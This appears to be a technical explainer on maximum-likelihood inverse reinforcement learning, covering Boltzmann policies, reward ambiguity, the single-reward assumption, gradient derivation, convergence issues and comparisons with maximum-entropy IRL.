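# Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption of a single reward function

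## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each action in a state. A program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Often nobody can write that function down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well, since it would need exact weights on following distance, speed, lane changes, pedestrians and more. Demonstrating good driving is much easier, and IRL starts from such demonstrations. IRL can work at scale, as in a model of route preferences based on 110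 million Google Maps trips, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the largest published application they know of.

The trips in a data set may have different purposes. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate et al., 2011) gives the example of a driver who goes carefully to the store one day and rushes to a meeting at work on another. Suppose a learner gets unlabeled recordings of both drives. Basic IRL assumes a single set of preferences, so it would look for one that accounts for all the driving, presumably that of somebody moderately careful and moderately rushed. A learner could instead infer that the driver wanted two different things and try to recover both.

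### States, actions and rewards

IRL uses a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions, but with an unknown reward function. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of the 2011 paper, explains the parts of an MDP using driving as an example. A state s describes the situation in enough detail to predict what comes next, including the car's speed, lane, and remaining fuel, and the positions of nearby cars. An action a is something the driver can do, such as braking or steering left. The transition probabilities T(s,a,s′) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Steering left puts the car in the left lane on a dry, empty road, and probably does on a slippery one. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the value of later rewards, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps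 away is worth 7.29 now. The learner is given these four parts and a set of demonstrations, and must infer the reward function. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them.

Most work in the area writes the reward as a weighted sum of features:

r(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + θ₂φ₂(s,a) + …

Each feature φ measures something about the state and action, and each weight θ sets how much that feature counts. One feature might equal 1 whenever the car is too close to the one ahead, and another might be the distance covered in the current step. The careful driver has a large negative weight on closeness, and the hurried driver has a large positive weight on distance. The learner knows the features and only has to find the weights, which makes the problem much smaller. However, no setting of the weights can express a preference that the features leave out.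 *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists sensitivity to the choice of features among the main difficulties of the field.

Rewards alone don't settle what to do, because an action with a poor immediate reward can lead somewhere good. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A perfect planner would always pick the action with the highest value. People don't, and a model that gave every other action a probability of zero would break at the first slip in the data. Maximum-likelihood IRL therefore uses a Boltzmann policy:

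π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)), with the sum over all actions a′ available in s.

The number β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. If one action has a value of 2 and the only alternative has a value of 0, the policy picks the better one with a probability of 50% at β = 0, about 88% at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 5. Rawat and Rust show that economists arrived at the same formula from different assumptions. In their models, the person always picks the best action, but the observer can't see everything that affects the choice. If the unseen part follows an extreme-value distribution, the choices look to the observer exactly like draws from a Boltzmann policy.

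### Recovering a reward or recovering behaviour

The aim of IRL is to find a reward function that can stand in for the demonstrator's. The closely related problem of apprenticeship learning is to find a policy that performs well under the demonstrator's reward function, whether or not that function is ever identified.

Abbeel and Ng show that a learner can do nearly as well as the demonstrator without recovering the true reward. Let the vector μ(π) contain the expected discounted feature totals of policy π. If the reward is linear in the features, with weights θ, the value of the policy is θ·μ(π). If the learner finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, then its value also lies within ε of the demonstrator's for every weight vector of length at most 1. The true weights are one such vector, so the bound holds for the true reward, which Abbeel and Ng acknowledge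 their algorithm may not recover.

One reason to recover the reward is that it can guide behavior in new situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. If the robot only copies the expert's turns, it won't know what to do at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it has learned a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan its own route. The other reason is that finding out whether the driver with two errands had one aim or two requires the reward functions themselves, or at least enough information about them to tell them apart.

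### Why there is no unique answer

Behaviour only weakly constrains the reward function. Many different reward functions make the observed policy optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns a total of zero, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward is formally a correct answer for any data. Vroman notes that the same is true of any other constant reward.

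Ruling out constants doesn't help much. Double every reward, or add the same amount to all of them, and the best policy stays where it was. Rawat and Rust describe a much larger family. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and replace the reward with

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′)h(s′) − h(s), with the sum over next states s′.

The new function adds a bonus for entering states with a high h and subtracts it on leaving. Over a whole course of action, these terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, so the policy does not change. Counting parameters also suggests that a policy does not determine a single reward function. With 100 states and four actions, a full table of rewards has 400 entries, but a policy has only 300 free numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. Requiring the reward to depend on only a few features can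 remove this ambiguity, provided the features are the right ones.

The ambiguity remains even without assuming a perfect demonstrator. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) covers three models of the demonstrator: strictly optimal, Boltzmann, and maximum-entropy, in which the demonstrator also gets some value from keeping choices random. Under each model, a whole set of rewards, called the feasible set, fits the same policy.

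None of this matters much while the world stays the same. It starts to matter when the world changes. Suppose h is higher nearer the store. The altered reward then pays for turning left at a certain junction, because turning left leads nearer the store. Now close the road on the left. The original reward gives no reason to turn there any more, but the altered one, as a table of states and actions, still pays for the turn. The two functions agreed about every drive before the closure and may disagree after it. (By the same token, watching one agent under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can remove most of the ambiguity.)

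The ambiguity also makes it awkward to say how well a method has done. Arora and Doshi go through the options. Comparing the learned reward with the true one, number by number, won't do, since a doubled reward would look badly wrong and yet lead to perfect behaviour. Comparing the two policies state by state is better, but it counts a mistake at one crucial junction as a small error. They settle on comparing what the policies are worth, and so does most of the work on several reward functions, usually under the name expected value difference (EVD):

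The expected value difference (EVD) is the expected value of the demonstrator's optimal policy minus the expected value of the policy derived from the learned reward, with both values computed under the true reward.

If the best policy earns 10 on average and the learned one earns 7, the EVD is 3. A lower EVD is better. Researchers can compute it only when they know the true reward, which in practice usually means in simulations where they wrote the reward themselves. An EVD of zero doesn't show that a method found the true reward, since any other reward in the feasible set that leads to the same policy would also score zero. For a driver with two reward functions, researchers have to compute two losses, one for each errand.

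### Choosing by likelihood

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning chooses the candidate reward function that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. The likelihood of a set of weights θ is found by taking the probability that the Boltzmann policy for θ assigns to each demonstrated action, then multiplying these probabilities across all steps of all demonstrations. A full likelihood would also include the state-transition probabilities, but if the learner already knows them, they are the same for every θ and don't affect the ranking.

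Suppose the driver comes up behind a slower car four times, stays behind it the first three times and passes it on the fourth. To simplify the arithmetic, let β = 1 and let the action values be the same each time. Three candidate rewards compare as follows.

| Candidate reward | Q(stay) | Q(pass) | Probability of staying | Likelihood | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881³ × 0.119 = 0.081 | −2.51 |
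| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500⁴ = 0.063 | −2.77 |
| Hurried | 0 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.269³ × 0.731 = 0.014 | −4.25 |

The careful reward has a higher likelihood than the zero reward. The zero reward was a valid answer when the only test was optimality, but it now fits poorly because it implies that the driver is equally likely to choose either action behind every slow car. The highest likelihood, 0.105, comes from a third reward, under which the two action values differ by about 1.10. This gap makes the probability of staying three quarters, which matches the record.

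Only the gap between the values affects the choice probabilities, though, so values of 102 and 100 would give the same ones as 2 and 0. Likelihood can distinguish rewards only if they lead to different choice probabilities. All the r_h variants of a given reward lead to the same probabilities, so they have the same likelihood.

The last column uses the logarithm because a product of many probabilities soon becomes too small to handle. A hundred choices at 0.5 each, for example, give about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and has its maximum at the same weights. MLIRL, which Babeş-Vroman and colleagues introduced in 2011, maximizes that sum by gradient ascent.

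### The single-reward assumption

Every factor in the product uses the same θ. This is the single-reward assumption, that one fixed reward function generated all the demonstrations in the data set. More precisely, it assumes that every action in every demonstration was drawn from the Boltzmann policy for a single weight vector θ, in the state where the action occurred.

Assuming a single reward function still allows a demonstrator to have several goals. A driver who cares about both safety and speed has one reward function as long as the weights between them stay fixed. The assumption also allows for mistakes, which β accounts for, and for differences in skill between demonstrators. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues note that much earlier work on learning from several experts gave them all the same reward function but let them differ in reliability.

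Whether the assumption holds also depends on what the state includes. If the recordings included whether the driver had a meeting that day, a single function could reward speed on meeting days and caution on the others, and the assumption would hold. It fails because the recordings leave this out. The unseen preferences in the economists' version of the model don't solve this problem, at least in the standard form that Rawat and Rust present. In that form, they are drawn anew at random at every step, whereas a meeting makes the driver hurry the whole way.

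The assumption of a single reward function can fail when demonstrators have different goals. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a train station, where travellers buy tickets and go to their trains, while people meeting passengers wait where they can be seen. If the recordings are labelled by person and each person keeps the same goal, an analyst can fit a separate reward function to each person's data.

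Knowing who the demonstrator is doesn't help when one person wants different things on different occasions, as with the store and the meeting. The analyst would need each drive to be labeled with its purpose. Those labels would split the problem into several ordinary IRL problems, but as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues observe, the learner usually doesn't have them.

The aim can also change partway through a demonstration. The driver sets out for the store, remembers the meeting and turns round. One reward function explains the first part of that drive and another explains the rest, so no single label would be right. People seem to allow for such changes when they watch each other. Vroman reports research by Baker and colleagues that compared three models of how people infer goals and found that the one that let goals change over time agreed best with human judgements. The four choices in the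 table could have come from a driver whose aim changed. A mildly careful driver who passes a quarter of the time and a very careful one who began to hurry just before the fourth car can both produce the same record of three stays and then a pass. A method that fits one reward function to that record will return the same weights for both drivers.

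## How does maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning work?

Ranking a few candidate rewards by likelihood is easy once their action values are known. But a learner starts with only the features and the demonstrations, and the weights could be any numbers. MLIRL takes a guess at the weights, computes the likelihood of the demonstrations under that guess, and uses the result to find a better guess.

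### The algorithm

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues start from random weights θ and repeat four steps.

1. Compute the action values Q(s,a) that follow from the current weights.
2. Turn those values into a Boltzmann policy π(a|s).
3. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities that this policy gives to the demonstrated actions. The total is the log-likelihood L(θ).
4. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that raises L fastest: θ ← θ + α∇L, where α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of L with respect to each weight.

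After a preset number of rounds, the algorithm returns the last weights. Step 3 can also include a multiplier for each demonstration, so that some count more than others. This is useful when demonstrations have to be sorted into groups.

Most of the work is in step 1. The standard tool is value iteration, which starts with a rough value for every state and improves it in repeated sweeps. In each sweep, the value of an action becomes its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it leads to, and the value of a state becomes that of its best action. MLIRL changes the last part. It sets the value of a state to the average of its action values, weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities:

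V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), with the sum over all actions a.

If β = 1 and the two available actions are worth 2 and 0, the maximum is 2 and this Boltzmann average is 1.76.

The Boltzmann average replaces the maximum because gradient ascent needs derivatives. MacGlashan and Littman, in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, explain that the maximum makes the action values non-differentiable in places. Where two actions tie, a tiny change in the weights can switch which one is best, and the gradient can change abruptly. The Boltzmann average is differentiable everywhere and approaches the maximum as β grows. It also fits the definition of Q(s,a) as the value of taking a and then following the policy, because that policy sometimes chooses lower-valued actions.

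The 2011 paper uses β = 0.5 and 100 sweeps of value iteration, while Vroman's thesis uses β = 0.75. Changing β mostly changes the scale of the reward, because the policy depends only on the product of β and the rewards. For example, raising β by half and cutting every weight by a third leaves all the choice probabilities the same. MacGlashan and Littman advise a β nearer zero when the demonstrator is likely to be noisy, but this has an effect only if something else keeps the weights from growing to compensate.

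### The gradient

Vroman computes the slopes alongside the values, in the same sweeps. Write ∂ⱼ for the derivative with respect to weight θⱼ. The thesis lets the reward depend only on the state, so r(s) = Σ θⱼφⱼ(s), and begins with V₀(s) = r(s) and ∂ⱼV₀(s) = φⱼ(s). Sweep n then computes, in order:

Qₙ(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) Vₙ₋₁(s′)

∂ⱼQₙ(s,a) = φⱼ(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) ∂ⱼVₙ₋₁(s′)

πₙ(a|s) = exp(βQₙ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQₙ(s,a′))

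∂ⱼπₙ(a|s) = β πₙ(a|s) [∂ⱼQₙ(s,a) − Σ πₙ(a′|s) ∂ⱼQₙ(s,a′)]

Vₙ(s) = Σ πₙ(a|s) Qₙ(s,a)

∂ⱼVₙ(s) = Σ [Qₙ(s,a) ∂ⱼπₙ(a|s) + πₙ(a|s) ∂ⱼQₙ(s,a)]

The sums in the first two lines run over next states s′ and the others over actions. If the reward also depends on the action, r(s,a) and φⱼ(s,a) take the places of r(s) and φⱼ(s). The derivative of log π is ∂ⱼπ/π, so after the last sweep the slope of the log-likelihood is

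∂ⱼL = β Σ [∂ⱼQ(s,a) − Σ π(a′|s) ∂ⱼQ(s,a′)],

where the outer sum runs over every demonstrated state and action.

∂ⱼQ(s,a) is roughly how much of feature j lies ahead after action a, with later encounters discounted. The bracket in the formula compares that amount for the demonstrator's action with the average over the actions the current policy would take. If the demonstrated actions lead to more distance covered than the policy's actions do on average, the weight on distance goes up.

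Vroman proves that the slopes average zero when the policy matches the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann policy π. In state s, the demonstrator chooses action a with probability π(a|s), and that action contributes ∂ⱼπ(a|s)/π(a|s) to the slope. The average contribution is therefore Σₐ ∂ⱼπ(a|s), the derivative of a sum of probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its derivative is 0. Given enough data, the algorithm stops changing the weights if it reaches the true ones, though it may also stop at others. The proof assumes that every action comes from the same policy, so it relies on the single-reward assumption.

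### One choice worked by hand

Suppose someone walking to a goal comes to a fork. Action a crosses a puddle, action b crosses dry ground, and both lead to the goal. There are three features (ground, puddle and goal), their weights start at zero, and β = 0.5. Both actions are then worth 0, so the policy picks each with probability 0.5.

Suppose the walker chooses b in one demonstration. Action b brings one unit of ground and action a brings none, so the policy yields half a unit on average. The slope for the ground weight is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. For the puddle weight it is 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. For the goal weight it is 0, because both actions bring the same discounted amount of goal. With a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.25, −0.25 and 0. The gap between the two action values is now 0.5, and the probability of b is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 0.5)) = 0.562. Further steps give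 the following values.

| Steps taken | Ground weight | Puddle weight | Gap Q(b) − Q(a) | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.47 | −0.47 | 0.94 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 0.66 | −0.66 | 1.32 | 0.660 |
| 10 | 1.55 | −1.55 | 3.10 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 3.87 | −3.87 | 7.7 | 0.98 |

The steps get smaller but never reach zero, because a wider gap always makes b more probable. No finite gap therefore maximizes the likelihood, which approaches 1 as the weights go to infinity. The same happens with a hundred demonstrations if the demonstrator chooses b in all of them.

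Even a little disagreement among the demonstrations prevents this. If three of four demonstrations choose b and one chooses a, the best fit gives b a probability of 0.75, the same as its observed frequency, as it did for the driver who stayed behind the slower car three times out of four. With β = 0.5, that probability requires a reward gap of ln 3 / 0.5, or about 2.2, and gradient ascent converges to that value.

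When the demonstrations all agree, something outside the likelihood has to limit the size of the weights. One option is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, the single demonstration of b gives a gap of about 2.4 and a probability of about 0.76. Another option is a hard limit. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. The 2011 algorithm has neither, but it stops after a fixed number of rounds, which limits the weights in practice. Vroman tried several numbers of rounds and kept the one that gave the best results. The strength of preference that MLIRL estimates for a very consistent demonstrator therefore depends partly on the number of rounds.

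The goal weight stays at zero in this example because both actions lead to the goal, so the choice between them carries no information about how much the walker values it. A goal weight of 50 would fit equally well, so the zero doesn't show that the walker is indifferent to the goal. The ground and puddle weights are only partly determined too, since adding 10 to both doesn't change the difference between them. They end up equal and opposite because both started at zero.

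### One demonstration in a grid with puddles

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate the full method on a 5 × 5 grid with the same three features. The only data is one path from a start square to a goal square, which is as short as possible and goes around the puddles. The fitted reward is highest at the goal and lower for puddles than for ground. The path has a likelihood of 0.1662 under this reward.

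That is high for a whole path, whose likelihood is the product of the probabilities of its moves. If the path had eight moves, it would correspond to about 0.80 per move. A constant reward makes all four directions equally likely, so it would give an eight-move path a likelihood of about 0.000015. The fork left the goal weight undetermined, but the weight matters here because many of the available moves lead away from the goal. A high reward at the goal explains why the demonstrator made none of those moves.

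It is less obvious that the walker was avoiding puddles. Someone who only wanted to reach the goal quickly could have taken this path by chance, since many others are equally short. But under a reward that treats puddles like ground, the walker often has two moves that are about equally good, so neither can have a probability much above one half. Three such ties limit the path's likelihood to about 0.125. Lowering the weight on puddles breaks many of these ties in favour of the demonstrated move, which raises the path's likelihood. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues point out that making the observed behaviour probable necessarily makes the alternatives improbable, so the fitted reward also explains why the demonstrator did not do something else.

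The inference is reasonable, but it is based on only one path. MLIRL doesn't include a prior that people are often indifferent to things, so it treats a dry path as deliberate even if a careless walker would have stayed dry one time in eight. More demonstrations would help, because a careless walker would eventually step in a puddle.

### Whether the Boltzmann average converges

Ordinary value iteration always converges. Taking a maximum is a non-expansion, which means that if two sets of action values differ by at most 1, their maxima also differ by at most 1. Discounting then shrinks any difference by a factor of γ in each sweep, so every starting guess leads to the same final values.

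The Boltzmann average is not a non-expansion. With β = 1, it is 1.76 for action values of 0 and 2, and 2.86 for 0 and 3, so a change of 1 in one action has moved the average by 1.10. It can even move the wrong way. For values of 0 and 4, the average is 3.93, and raising the worse action from 0 to 1 lowers it to 3.86, because the policy now picks that action more often. Vroman's last recursion shows where this comes from. With its terms collected, it reads

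∂ⱼV(s) = Σ π(a|s) [1 + β(Q(s,a) − V(s))] ∂ⱼQ(s,a).

The bracket is greater than 1 for actions that are better than average, and negative for actions that are worse than average by more than 1/β.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues left open whether value iteration with this average converges over an infinite horizon. They avoided the question by running a fixed number of sweeps. A hundred sweeps from a fixed starting point give well-defined values and slopes, even if further sweeps would not converge.

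According to *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018), Littman, who later co-wrote the 2011 paper, showed by counterexample in 1996 that the softmax operation is not a contraction, so the usual proof of convergence fails. That doesn't by itself show that anything goes wrong, but Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where it does. In their example, which has two states, two actions and γ = 0.98, value iteration at β = 16.55 has two fixed points, so the answer depends on the starting guess. Some sweeps move the values further from both points, and progress between the two points is extremely slow. SARSA, an algorithm that learns action values from experience, kept moving back and forth between them.

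Such cases seem to be uncommon. Asadi and Littman also generated 200 random decision processes. Value iteration with the Boltzmann average failed to finish within 1,000 sweeps on 8 of them, and 3 had more than one fixed point. Strong discounting also helps the values converge. With two actions, the average magnifies the difference between two sets of value estimates by a factor of at most about 1.2, so the values converge for any γ below 0.83.

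Only the product of β and the rewards matters, so the 2011 paper's β of 0.5 with rewards 33 times as large gives the same problem as a β of 16.55. The weights grow when the demonstrations agree with each other, so a long run of gradient ascent could move the learner from a range where planning is safe into one where it isn't.

Increasing β from sweep to sweep can restore convergence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove that value iteration then reaches the true optimal values, provided β grows without limit. For a fixed β, they show that the values end up within log(number of actions) / (β(1 − γ)) of the optimal ones. With four actions, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 27.7. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the bound is uninformative, because all values lie between −10 and 10 and so can't differ by more than 20. A growing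 β is better suited to an agent that is trying to act optimally than to a model of someone who makes mistakes.

Asadi and Littman propose a different average, which they call mellowmax. For n action values x₁ to xₙ, it is

mm(x) = (1/ω) log[(1/n) Σ exp(ωxᵢ)],

where ω plays a role like that of β. Mellowmax approaches the maximum as ω grows and the plain mean as ω approaches 0. Its slope with respect to each action value is just the Boltzmann probability of that action. These slopes are never negative and add up to 1, so mellowmax is a non-expansion and value iteration has a single resting point. For ω = 1, changing the values from 0 and 2 to 0 and 3 moves it by 0.92. On the same 200 random problems, every run finished, in 201 sweeps on average against 232 for the Boltzmann average. Asadi and Littman name maximum-likelihood IRL as a place where mellowmax might be more stable and efficient,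 though their experiments didn't include any IRL.

Mellowmax has drawbacks too. According to *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (2020), a badly chosen ω can make its values much smaller than the maximum when rewards are sparse or there are many actions. If one action is worth 1 and nine are worth 0, mellowmax at ω = 1 is only 0.16. (The Boltzmann average at β = 1 isn't much better, at 0.23.) The mellowmax value of a state also differs from what a Boltzmann policy with β = ω would earn there on average. Asadi and Littman get the two to agree by choosing a separate β for each state. Applying this to a demonstrator would mean assuming that people are more careful in some states than in others, in a pattern set by the formula.

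If β is the same in every state and every state offers the same number of actions, replacing the Boltzmann average with mellowmax at ω = β, and changing nothing else, turns MLIRL's demonstrator into the well-known maximum-entropy demonstrator, who gets some value from keeping choices random. The value of a state to the maximum-entropy demonstrator is given by the log-sum-exp function, which is mellowmax without the 1/n. Dropping the 1/n adds the same constant to all the action values, so it doesn't change the policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that value iteration with log-sum-exp has a unique fixed point and that each iteration multiplies the error by at most γ.

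### Local maxima

In the fork example, the log-likelihood had no false peaks because the action values were simple sums of the weights. Over several steps, the weights also affect the values through the policy's later choices, and the likelihood can have several peaks of different heights. The peak that gradient ascent climbs depends on the starting weights. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which uses the same Boltzmann form of the likelihood, guarantees only locally optimal weights.

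Ratia and colleagues saw the effect of local maxima in a grid where the agent has to walk along a narrow passage beside a pit to reach a slightly better corner. They compared two other methods with a likelihood method that is very close to MLIRL but plans with the ordinary maximum and uses the Boltzmann formula only for the choice probabilities. Some runs got stuck on rewards under which the agent fell into the pit from certain squares, or took a slow way out of it. The likelihood method was affected least, and only slightly. Its policies earned 0.987 on average over ten runs, against 0.996 for the demonstrator. The obvious precaution is to start from several sets of random weights and keep the result with the highest likelihood, which multiplies the computing time.

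Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) prove in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that, under the maximum-entropy model, the log-likelihood is concave if the reward is linear in the features. It then has no local maxima below the global maximum, and any weights at which its gradient is zero are the best possible.

It isn't hard to see why. Take β = 1. With log-sum-exp values, the log-probability of an action is exactly Q(s,a) − V(s), which equals

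r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′)V(s′) − V(s).

We can add this up over a demonstration, multiplying the step at time t by γᵗ. On average, the discounted value of each next state cancels against the −V(s) of the following step, leaving the total discounted reward minus V(s₀), the value of the starting state. The total reward is linear in the reward weights. V(s₀) is the best that any policy could achieve, so it is a maximum over many linear functions of those weights, which curves upwards. Subtracting it leaves a function that curves downwards and so has no false peaks. With the Boltzmann average, the terms don't cancel, because the log-probability contains a log-sum-exp that differs from the state's value.

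The result holds for a log-likelihood that discounts later steps and averages over everything the demonstrator might do. MLIRL's log-likelihood is a sum over a limited number of recorded steps, without discounting, so switching to log-sum-exp wouldn't automatically give MLIRL the same guarantee.

### The cost of planning at every step

Changing the weights changes the action values, so the learner has to plan again before each gradient step. On a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, 100 sweeps require 10,000 updates of action values. Each update also needs a derivative for each of the three weights, so one gradient step takes 40,000 calculations and a thousand steps take 40 million. A computer can do this quickly. Vroman reports 40 seconds for 1,000 gradient steps on a 3.2 GHz processor, using an 8 × 8 grid with 16 features and only 15 sweeps per step. But the number of states multiplies with each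 variable needed to describe a state, so ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

In economics, an algorithm that Rust published in 1987 has the same nested structure, solving the decision problem again for every set of parameters it tries. Kang lists dimensionality as one limit of the classical methods that grew out of this line of work. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) still identifies the full planning problem inside each reward update as the reason classic IRL takes so much computation.

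Approximating the gradient can save time. Ratia and colleagues tried assuming that a small change in the weights does not change the policy, so that the derivative of an action value is the discounted feature total under the current policy. They also tried stopping the recursion for the derivatives after a single step. On a sailing problem with shifting wind, 100 rounds took 332 seconds with the full recursion, 53 with the fixed-policy assumption and 35 with the single step. All three versions of the likelihood method earned the same as the demonstrator, so an approximate gradient was good enough on that problem.

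MacGlashan and Littman instead shorten the planning by having the learner look only a fixed number of steps ahead. On a 30 × 30 grid with four demonstrations, training took 8.0 seconds with a horizon of 45 steps, which was long enough to reach the goal, and 1.7 seconds with a horizon of 6. In three tests with new starting points or a new goal, the long-horizon learner hit no obstacles, while the short-horizon learner reached the goal each time but hit four obstacles in total. To reach the goal, the short-horizon learner needed extra features for the distance to the nearest cell of each type. Its reward function then rose gradually towards the goal, much like the value function of the original task, whereas the demonstrators' reward was a few isolated numbers. The learned reward function was useful for choosing actions but represented what the demonstrators wanted less accurately.

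More recent methods update the reward without finishing the planning first. Zeng and colleagues alternate one improvement of the policy with one change to the reward weights in a single loop. In the maximum-entropy model, the slope of the discounted log-likelihood for each weight is the demonstrator's discounted total of that feature minus the policy's own total. The learner can estimate this slope from one recorded demonstration and one simulated run, without carrying derivatives through value iteration. The policy can lag behind the reward, which makes the estimated slope correspond to slightly outdated weights. Zeng and colleagues therefore keep the reward steps small enough for the policy to catch up, and they prove that the average squared gradient shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N over N rounds. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025)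 treats this single loop as the defining advantage of maximum-likelihood IRL, a name that by then usually meant the maximum-entropy version and not the Boltzmann average of 2011.

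## How does it compare with other ways to fit one reward function?

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues built MLIRL from parts of existing methods. Like Bayesian IRL, it assumes that the demonstrator randomises each action separately. Like maximum entropy IRL, it looks for the reward that makes the data most likely, and like policy matching, it searches by following a gradient. The table compares MLIRL with its main alternatives in their original forms.

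| Method | What is random | What it optimises | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Nothing; the demonstrator is close to optimal | The distance between the learner's feature totals and the demonstrator's | A policy or a mix of policies |
| Maximum entropy IRL | The choice of a whole path | The likelihood of the demonstrated paths | One set of reward weights |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | Each action, given the past | The likelihood of the demonstrated actions, for a demonstrator who values keeping choices random | One set of reward weights |
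| Bayesian IRL | Each action; the reward is also uncertain | Nothing; it updates a prior | A probability distribution over rewards, often reduced to its mean |
| MLIRL | Each action | The likelihood of the demonstrated actions | One set of reward weights |

### From matching features to random paths

Abbeel and Ng use feature matching. They showed that a policy with the same feature totals as the demonstrator earns the same reward. Their projection algorithm starts from the totals of an arbitrary policy. It sets the reward weights to the demonstrator's totals minus the current totals, so a feature that the demonstrator collects more of gets a positive weight. It then finds the best policy for those weights and moves the current totals to the point closest to the demonstrator's on the line between the current totals and the new policy's. It repeats these steps until the current totals are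 close to the demonstrator's. A point partway along the line corresponds to a mix of policies, from which the learner picks one at random before it starts.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that many different mixes can match the same totals, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer any of them. Their solution is to choose the distribution over paths that has the right average totals and is otherwise as even as possible, which means that it has the highest entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

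P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ),

where f(path) is the feature totals along the path and Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and an extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to show how maximum entropy IRL differs from randomising each action. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road and then split. If the driver randomises at each junction, as in MLIRL, the separate route gets 50% of the trips and the others get 25% each. Under maximum entropy IRL, each route gets a third. Randomising by action therefore favours routes with few branches, and the route with the highest reward isn't always the most likely. But the shares under maximum entropy IRL depend on what counts as a separate path. If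 a map shows one of the roads as two parallel lanes, that road gets two shares. Which model is better depends on whether drivers compare whole routes or decide as they go.

Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, fitting them to 20% of the usable trips and predicting the other 7,403. The most likely route under maximum entropy IRL covered 78.8% of the distance actually driven, against 77.3% for the action-based model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The difference between the first two was small but statistically significant. Maximum entropy IRL also gave the actual routes nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did, on average (by the geometric mean). Part of that advantage may come from a shortcut in the fitting, which considered only a fixed set of reasonably good paths and so spread the probability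 over fewer paths. The action-based model also differed slightly from MLIRL because it used the values of the best policy instead of the Boltzmann average.

Roads are an easy case because turning left reliably puts the car on the left-hand road. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues approximate the path distribution by multiplying exp(θ·f(path)) by the transition probabilities, assuming that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. This approximation favours risky actions. Suppose a safe action earns 1 and a risky one earns 2 or 0 with equal probability, so both earn 1 on average. The approximation weights the safe action by exp(1) = 2.72 and the risky one by the average of exp(2) and exp(0), which is 4.19, so it predicts that the demonstrator will gamble 61% of the time.

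Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart introduced in 2010, predicts 50%. It counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, and each choice can depend on what has happened so far but not on future random outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this removes a bonus for the randomness of the environment, which would otherwise make the learned policy favour unpredictable states. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the reward is linear in the features, matching features with maximum causal entropy and maximising the discounted likelihood of the actions are dual problems with the same solution.

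### A distribution over rewards

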